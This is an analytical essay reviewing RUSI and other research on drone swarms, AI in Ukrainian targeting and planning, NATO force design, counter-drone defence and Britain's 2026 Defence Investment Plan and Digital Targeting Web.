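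Drone light shows make swarming look easier than it is in war. At a show, one computer on the ground tracks and directs every drone. In a war, the enemy could jam the signals or strike the ground station, so each drone needs its own sensors, a radio that resists jamming, and a computer that can combine information from the whole swarm and respond to it. Bronk and Watling pointed out that this doesn't require advances in AI, but it makes each drone more expensive, and the army has to keep sending enough of them at once. They judged that swarming would probably be uneconomical beyond the opening of a campaign.

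Bronk and Watling expected swarms to be most useful for overwhelming air defences from several directions. But Russia was already doing this against fixed sites with ordinary one-way attack drones, by timing launches and planning different routes. Bronk and Watling also saw value in simpler cooperation between drones. For example, one drone could fly high and relay commands to others flying low, and another could climb to replace it if it was shot down.

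In July 2026, Robert Tollast wrote in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that the processors, cameras and laser sensors needed for autonomous navigation had become cheap enough to use up like ammunition. That weakens the 2024 argument about cost, although he didn't give a price for a complete drone to compare with the $80,000 estimate.

Tollast nevertheless found that swarms had not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. A Ukrainian specialist described the combat swarm to him as "the holy grail". Tollast thinks the near-term gain is in letting one operator direct many drones. A mission-planning app could let a single person or team send tens of fixed-wing drones on a long-range attack by different routes, with much less planning time. The drones could also turn back or change course when they met jamming, even if they could not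 make decisions as a group.

Letting one person direct many drones would ease the shortage of trained operators. Ukraine trained only about 5,000 in 2025, according to Tollast. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, but Tollast says that 100 drones are now possible. Controlling that many is easier in a trial than when an enemy is jamming the drones and hunting for the operator.

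Tollast's main example from the war is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian strategic bombers. Ukraine used 117 partly autonomous drones with autopilot software and machine vision, and open-source software was critical to the operation. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like" and treats it as a sign of the technology's potential. He gives the number of drones but not of operators, so Spiderweb is better evidence that cheap autopilots can be used in a large coordinated attack than that one person can control many drones.

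### AI in targeting and planning

Sylvia's November 2026 article on the wider use of AI starts with data. AI models need large amounts of good data for training, and reliable data when soldiers use them. An army therefore has to connect its sensors, networks and computers before AI can do much with the data. Ukraine's armed forces and their innovation are fairly decentralised, so commanders often struggle to get reliable data even for a routine picture of the battlefield, let alone the consistent data that advanced models require.

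According to Sylvia, this is why AI in Ukraine mostly does narrow jobs, such as tracking an object in a video or helping a drone navigate without satellites. It rarely carries out a whole attack.

The Sky Sentinel gun turret is Sylvia's clearest example. In theory it can engage Russian drones by itself, but soldiers rarely, if ever, use that mode. Ukrainian technicians and users said it was immature and largely ineffective because there was too little good data to train it. They get better results when a person controls the turret remotely. Sylvia doesn't expect this to change soon, because Russia keeps changing its long-range drones, which makes the training harder.

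Planning software has similar limits. More Ukrainian teams are experimenting with tools that suggest possible courses of action. These tools show promise, but they help only if there is enough relevant data, staff understand the particular model's strengths and weaknesses, and the model is sophisticated enough to be useful despite gaps in the data or the staff's knowledge. Sylvia finds these conditions rare enough to question whether armies should prioritise AI for its own sake.

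Sylvia thinks Ukraine has gained more from connecting its systems, and gives DELTA as the main example. DELTA began as software that gave users a shared picture of the battlefield, and now also supports targeting and operational planning. Soldiers use it through a web browser, usually over a reasonably fast and resilient connection. Most of it runs on commercial-scale computing infrastructure outside Ukraine, while some applications and data that troops need quickly are kept closer to them. A drone sighting is more valuable when an artillery unit and a headquarters can both see it, whether or not AI helped find the target.

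CSIS supports much of this. It found that Ukraine increasingly requires manufacturers to connect their drones to shared battlefield software, and that suppliers had linked systems including American Skydio drones to DELTA. It also found that AI was automating separate functions, while people still decided whether to attack. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked without infantry, using dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles and FPV drones, all operated remotely by people. CSIS adds that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" to mean "uncrewed", so claims about autonomous weapons may refer to remotely operated ones.

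The two accounts differ most on data. Sylvia says that AI depends on large quantities of it, whereas CSIS describes Ukrainian companies training small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips and be updated quickly. Both can be true, because a drone that only has to recognise a few types of vehicle needs much less data than software that helps plan an operation. But even a system with a narrow job can run short of data if its targets keep changing, as Sky Sentinel shows.

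CSIS also gives AI more credit away from the front, reporting that it replaces 99% of human labour in analysing sound and text for intelligence, including Russian group chats and intercepted messages. Sylvia agrees that such tools greatly increase how much information an army can process. The disagreement is therefore mostly about priorities, and neither study measures how much AI or better connections improved combat results. The two effects are also hard to separate, because an AI tool that works well on DELTA's data would be a success for both.

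## What should Western militaries copy, and what should they not?

RUSI's researchers agree that NATO armies need drones and urgently need protection from Russian ones. They are less sure how much drones can replace. A Defense News (2025) article on the debate asked why armies shouldn't build $500 drones instead of $5 million tanks if robots are the future.

### Bronk's four reasons

In summer 2025 Justin Bronk argued in an essay for RUSI that NATO should not rely on masses of small drones and one-way attack drones in place of its traditional weapons. He gave four reasons:

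- Russia has the most formidable counter-drone defences in the world.
- Russia keeps improving them, because Ukraine depends so heavily on drones.
- Ukraine is still slowly losing ground, despite being a world leader in drones.
- NATO has a better option, which is to win control of the air and use aircraft against Russian ground forces.

There is strong evidence of Russia's defences against drones. Bronk describes vehicles and positions covered in netting, bar armour and short-range jammers, and recruits who learn to shoot at drones during their brief training. Most Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets. But drones still cause most Russian losses, so strong defences do not by themselves make drones a bad purchase. The alternatives would have to do better, and Russia also has strong defences against aircraft. Bronk argues that an army relying on cheap drones is far easier to counter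 than one that combines aircraft, armour and artillery. That is a good argument against relying on any single weapon, but it doesn't show how NATO should divide its money among drones, aircraft, armour and artillery.

Robert Tollast supports the claim that Russia is concentrating on drones. He said in the Financial Times' *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) that Moscow had made a huge effort to absorb what Ukraine had learned. Bronk adds that this leaves Russia less time to prepare for NATO's traditional strengths. That is harder to establish, because crews who track and shoot at long-range drones every week also get practice that could help them against aircraft.

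### Do Ukraine's losses show the limits of drones?

Ukraine aimed to build 4.5 million drones in 2025, but Bronk points out that Russia's invasion force was larger than ever and still advancing. In the first two years of the war, by contrast, Ukraine inflicted devastating defeats with massed artillery, anti-tank missiles and well-motivated infantry.

Ukraine also ran short of soldiers and shells between those periods, so drones were not the only change. Bronk acknowledges this, and said in Geopolitics Decanted's *Why Drones Can't Replace Traditional Firepower* (2025) that Ukraine had become over-dependent on drones "out of necessity". Jack Watling also stresses the shortage of recruits. Without drones, Ukraine might have lost much more ground.

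Jennifer Kavanagh, of the American think tank Defense Priorities, argues that drones have mainly helped defenders and will bring Ukraine only marginal benefits until it fixes its shortages of people and equipment. Ukraine's losses are therefore good evidence that drones cannot make up for missing infantry and shells, but they provide little evidence of what drones would add to an army that had enough of both. The warning is still relevant to European armies that are also short of soldiers.

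Ukraine's renewed drone advantage and small counterattacks in 2026 have weakened Bronk's third reason. David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, argues that Ukraine's innovation in uncrewed systems has offset Russia's advantages in manpower, firepower and economic size, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept of warfare" from Ukraine*.

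Bronk's broad point, that Ukraine had lost ground despite being good at drones, looks weaker than it did in 2025. But Ukraine's recovery also involved armour and better combined arms, so his narrower point, that drones work best alongside other weapons, looks at least as strong as it did then.

### Could European air forces win control of the air?

Bronk would use drones to help aircraft and artillery get through Russian air defences. Ground forces would launch cheap decoys, jammers and one-way attack drones to occupy Russian radars and use up interceptors, so that better missiles could destroy the defences. Ukraine has used similar tactics since 2023 to help American ATACMS missiles reach Russian S-400 air defence systems. Once the defences were weak enough, jets could drop several guided bombs per flight, each costing $20,000 to $30,000.

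Those prices leave out the jets, the pilots and the campaign needed to make the sky safe enough for them. Bronk's main example is Israel's air campaign against Iran, a country with thousands of missiles and hundreds of thousands of drones. But the threat to jets in flight comes from surface-to-air missiles, not ballistic missiles or attack drones, and Russia's surface-to-air missiles are much harder to overcome than Iran's.

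In Ukraine, each side's air defences have largely kept the other's aircraft away. In Defense News' *Britain's Royal Air Force chief says drone swarms ready to crack enemy defenses*, Bronk said this had "far more serious implications" for Western forces than for Russia or Ukraine, which both depend on large armies and artillery. He thinks European air forces have a viable way to beat Russia's air defences, but only with urgent investment. He doesn't estimate how long that would take or how many aircraft they would lose.

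NATO's leaders want to be ready to deter Russia by 2028. Britain's next F-35s include a new version that isn't due until the early 2030s, and Britain hopes to fly a demonstrator of an uncrewed jet by 2030, according to the UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). European countries already have capable fighters, so they could still gain control of the air, but their armies should prepare to fight for a while without it.

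### The case for a revolution

Petraeus, who is RUSI's Senior Vice President, wants much more drastic change than Bronk. He made his case in a lecture to the House of Lords on 1 September 2026, which RUSI published as *The Special Relationship in an Era of Strategic Transformation* (Petraeus, 2026). The UK Defence Journal reported that he called for changes to force structure, training, procurement, military education and personnel policy. He thinks the main lesson is that "the very concept of warfare is changing", and he sees inertia as a bigger obstacle than money.

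According to RUSI's *Episode 128*, a summary of an interview with Petraeus, uncrewed systems now account for nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded at the front, and Ukraine makes about eight million drones a year. It updates their software weekly and their hardware every few weeks, faster than any Western procurement system. In Kyiv Post's *Ex-CIA Director Says US Must Learn 'New Concept of Warfare' From Ukraine*, Petraeus said he would replace an armoured battalion with a drone battalion, and dismissed the idea of giving an armoured one 50 drones.

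Others agree with him about the scale of the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a "revolution in military affairs", a structural shift in how wars are fought. Bronk had criticised people who used that phrase to declare tanks and air superiority obsolete. The Atlantic Council's *The art of war is undergoing a technological revolution in Ukraine* makes the stronger claim that tanks and artillery are too expensive and unsuited to the new threats.

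Cost is a good argument for drones. An FPV drone costs about a tenth as much as an artillery shell, according to the Odessa Journal. Even if it takes about ten drones to destroy an armoured vehicle, together they cost about as much as one shell, and an ordinary shell rarely destroys a vehicle by itself. The comparison leaves out pilots, support teams and the time an attack takes, but it helps explain why Ukraine would want so many drones even if it had plenty of shells.

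The casualty figures are weaker evidence for scrapping tanks. They record which weapon hit a soldier, not what forced him into the open or who took the ground afterwards. Petraeus's claim that armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped fits most of the front, but the successful assault units Watling studied still use tanks and armoured carriers. Tanks may have declined for good, or they may be struggling because neither side controls the air and Ukraine is short of the troops and equipment that should accompany them. If the second explanation is right, an army that scraps its tanks will have made a mistake that is hard to reverse.

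An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point takes a position between Bronk's and Petraeus's. It argues that drones will let American ground forces manoeuvre again, and that concentrating on stopping enemy drones would deprive those forces of their own.

### Larger battlegroups and repairable vehicles

In his 2025 advice to NATO, Watling also proposes major change, but he would reorganise the army around a wider mix of weapons. An attack now involves drones, jamming, air defence and remote resupply as well as infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers. Units one level below the brigade therefore have to do the coordination that brigade headquarters used to do.

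Watling estimates that a battalion attacking with one of its companies will probably need another battalion of supporting units. The attacking battalion's other companies then take turns attacking later objectives. A NATO battlegroup, usually a battalion with other units attached, would grow to the size of a regiment, so an army that stayed the same size could field fewer of them.

He also suggests dividing responsibility by the Ukrainian zones of battle. The brigade would fight in the contested zone, the division in the middle battle area and the corps in the deep.

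Watling's priority for vehicles is that they can be repaired quickly. Ukrainian crews like the protection of Western tanks, but their commanders find that they soon have fewer available because the tanks are heavy and hard to fix. If every operation brings several hits, a slightly weaker tank that returns within days may be more useful than a stronger one that spends months in a workshop. Watling recommends armour and sensors that mechanics can replace in sections, and says militaries should probably move away from rubber tracks.

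Ukrainian units developed these methods without control of the air, so the methods would be useful if Bronk's hopes for European air power prove too optimistic. Watling thinks many details of the current fighting will become outdated but the general approach will last.

### Do drones reduce the need for soldiers?

*Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*, by Watling and Tollast (RUSI, 19 November 2026), concludes that drones help a battalion see, strike, survive and move but do not reduce the number of people it needs. According to Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel*, the paper considers how a typical British light infantry battalion of 561 people could use drones for reconnaissance, attack, interception and resupply.

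Each of those jobs needs people to operate, maintain, supply and protect the drones. Tollast told Forces News that a star pilot depends on radio specialists, concealment experts and people who dig the team's positions. He and Watling would move some of a battalion's reconnaissance troops to drone surveillance but preserve their skills in hiding and observing. They would keep the battalion's mortars and anti-tank weapons, and they want drone operators to remain capable soldiers.

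Four months earlier, Tollast had written for RUSI that letting one operator control many drones promises to be a "force multiplier". These views are compatible, because if one pilot can fly ten drones instead of one, the army needs fewer pilots for the same attack, but others still have to transport, arm and repair all ten. Tollast also warned that counting only operators is misleading. The British Army has several hundred drone operators, probably less than half a percent of the force, but each relies on drivers and specialists in communications, explosives, electronic warfare and engineering.

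The savings are likely to be larger for long-range drones because software can do more of the planning. A more optimistic guest commentary for RUSI argues that autonomy and better networks let a force achieve more without a matching increase in troops.

An army can have good reason to buy ground robots that reduce the danger to its soldiers, even if it still needs just as many people. Ukrainian officials said that one armed robot held a position for almost six weeks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. In November 2026 a Russian unit released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian robots attacking without infantry, according to Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers*. Neither case shows how many people it took to run the robots.

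### Buying drones that go out of date

Procurement systems that take years are poorly suited to drones that need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. Bronk and Watling recommended in 2024 that armies buy subsystems separately instead of a finished drone from one supplier. Specialists within the army could then keep the airframe, which is the least important part and changes least, and replace a radio that Russia had learned to jam. Bronk and Watling would put most types of drone in specialist units with the skills to do this, and distribute only some of the simpler ones widely.

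Bronk and Watling also called regulation a major constraint. Safety rules keep drones from colliding with other aircraft, but in NATO countries they add so much cost and delay that, in their view, those countries could not use drones effectively. Some of the delay protects people who share the airspace, but armies still need a way to approve a new radio or a software update in weeks.

Tollast says Britain has been reluctant to buy drones at all because it fears they will become obsolete. He thinks this fear is less and less justified, because new software can keep existing components useful for years. Soldiers also need real drones to practise with before they can work out how to improve them.

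In September 2026 the British Army spent £16 million on 1,000 small drones for surveillance and training (Cawley, 2026). Ukraine makes eight million drones a year, or 1,000 in a little over an hour, though many are much cheaper attack drones. Soldiers can learn to use drones with a purchase as small as Britain's, but if Britain had to fight with them, it would need factories ready to expand production. Bronk doubts that even hundreds of thousands of drones, bought slowly and used by less experienced forces, would transform what NATO can do.

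### Defending every unit

The case for counter-drone defence doesn't depend on who is right about tanks or air power. In RUSI's *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, published in October 2024, Watling and Bronk called it a basic requirement for any army on a modern battlefield. The British Army and most other NATO land forces had no organised version of it. They proposed giving each level of the army its own part:

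| Level | Main counter-drone tasks |
|---|---|
| Platoon | Detect drones and use jammers for self-protection |
| Company | Identify drones with sensors that do not give off signals |
| Battalion | Shoot drones down with guns and interceptors, and keep the lower units' jammers up to date |
| Brigade | Send extra counter-drone teams where needed, use directed-energy weapons against reconnaissance drones, and manage radio frequencies |
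| Division | Combine drone sightings with the wider air defence picture and coordinate the defence |

No single weapon works against every drone. The Ukrainian units Watling visited in 2025 used FPV drones against slow reconnaissance drones, radar-guided interceptors against higher-flying one-way attack drones, and jammers and gun turrets against FPVs. They kept their larger air defences for aircraft. Watling and Bronk had warned NATO against buying equipment too specialised to keep up with new threats. Ukraine's cheap interceptors later showed this weakness against Russia's jet-powered drones.

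Bronk now considers counter-drone defence a minimum requirement for any NATO army that has to fight Russia. Training is a serious obstacle. Tollast asks how infantry can safely practise shooting at targets in every direction on a firing range, and where British troops can rehearse electronic warfare on a large scale. In their 2026 paper, Tollast and Watling recommend dedicated interception teams in every battalion, linked to the brigade's air defences.

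### Britain's bet

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set out a "20-40-40" mix for the army: 20% crewed platforms such as tanks, 40% reusable uncrewed systems and 40% consumables. The consumables include shells, rockets and missiles as well as one-way attack drones, so drones would make up less than 80% of the mix.

The government published its Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026. It promises more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, which is less than 2% of the £298 billion defence total. The army gets £1.6 billion of new investment in drones and in ASGARD, a project that uses AI and digital networks to find and strike targets faster. The Challenger 3, Ajax and Boxer armoured vehicles receive £4.4 billion. The Typhoon, the F-35 and the planned next-generation fighter receive £16.2 billion, compared with £300 million for uncrewed jets to fly alongside them. The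 plan also describes artillery as the army's most dependable weapon in all weather.

Britain's spending is closer to Bronk's advice than to Petraeus's. Petraeus welcomed the plan but called it only the beginning of a larger transformation.

Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, told The Economist that Britain's emphasis on autonomy is "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error" unless the country buys and introduces the technology quickly (*Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind*, 2026).

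Britain is risking more than the money it spends on drones, because it is also giving up crewed equipment. The army will start retiring its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters in 2027 and is counting partly on new drones to fill the gap. The defence news site TWZ reports that the navy is giving up its future destroyer for a mix of crewed and autonomous vessels. It describes some of the plan's uncrewed systems as very high-risk and still early in development. If these systems arrive late, Britain could have neither the old capability nor the new one. The House of Lords Library found broad support for the plan's direction but recurring doubts about whether Britain can deliver it quickly enough.

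### The Digital Targeting Web

The plan includes £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, a set of connected systems meant to help British forces find targets, decide what to do and strike faster. It is the British project to which Noah Sylvia's work on DELTA is most relevant. In his November 2026 article for RUSI, Sylvia concluded that Britain should make the software that links different sources of data flexible and give someone strong authority to put the whole system in place. The software needs to be flexible because British forces will keep adding new drones and sensors. Without strong central authority, each service may buy equipment that can't share data with the rest.

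Britain has not yet followed the second lesson. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the digital targeting web's results but has "limited authority to compel" others, according to RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*. A separate group handles technical delivery, and the army, navy and air force each have their own responsibilities. If nobody can make the final decision, more money will not settle a dispute between them.

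Faster targeting also leaves less time to catch mistakes. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill examine the problems that arise when automation shortens the time for decisions. According to the UK Defence Journal, they criticise a principle adopted by the web's own team, arguing that legal and ethical checks can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. For those checks to prevent unlawful or mistaken strikes, Britain has to design the system to give people enough time to carry them out.
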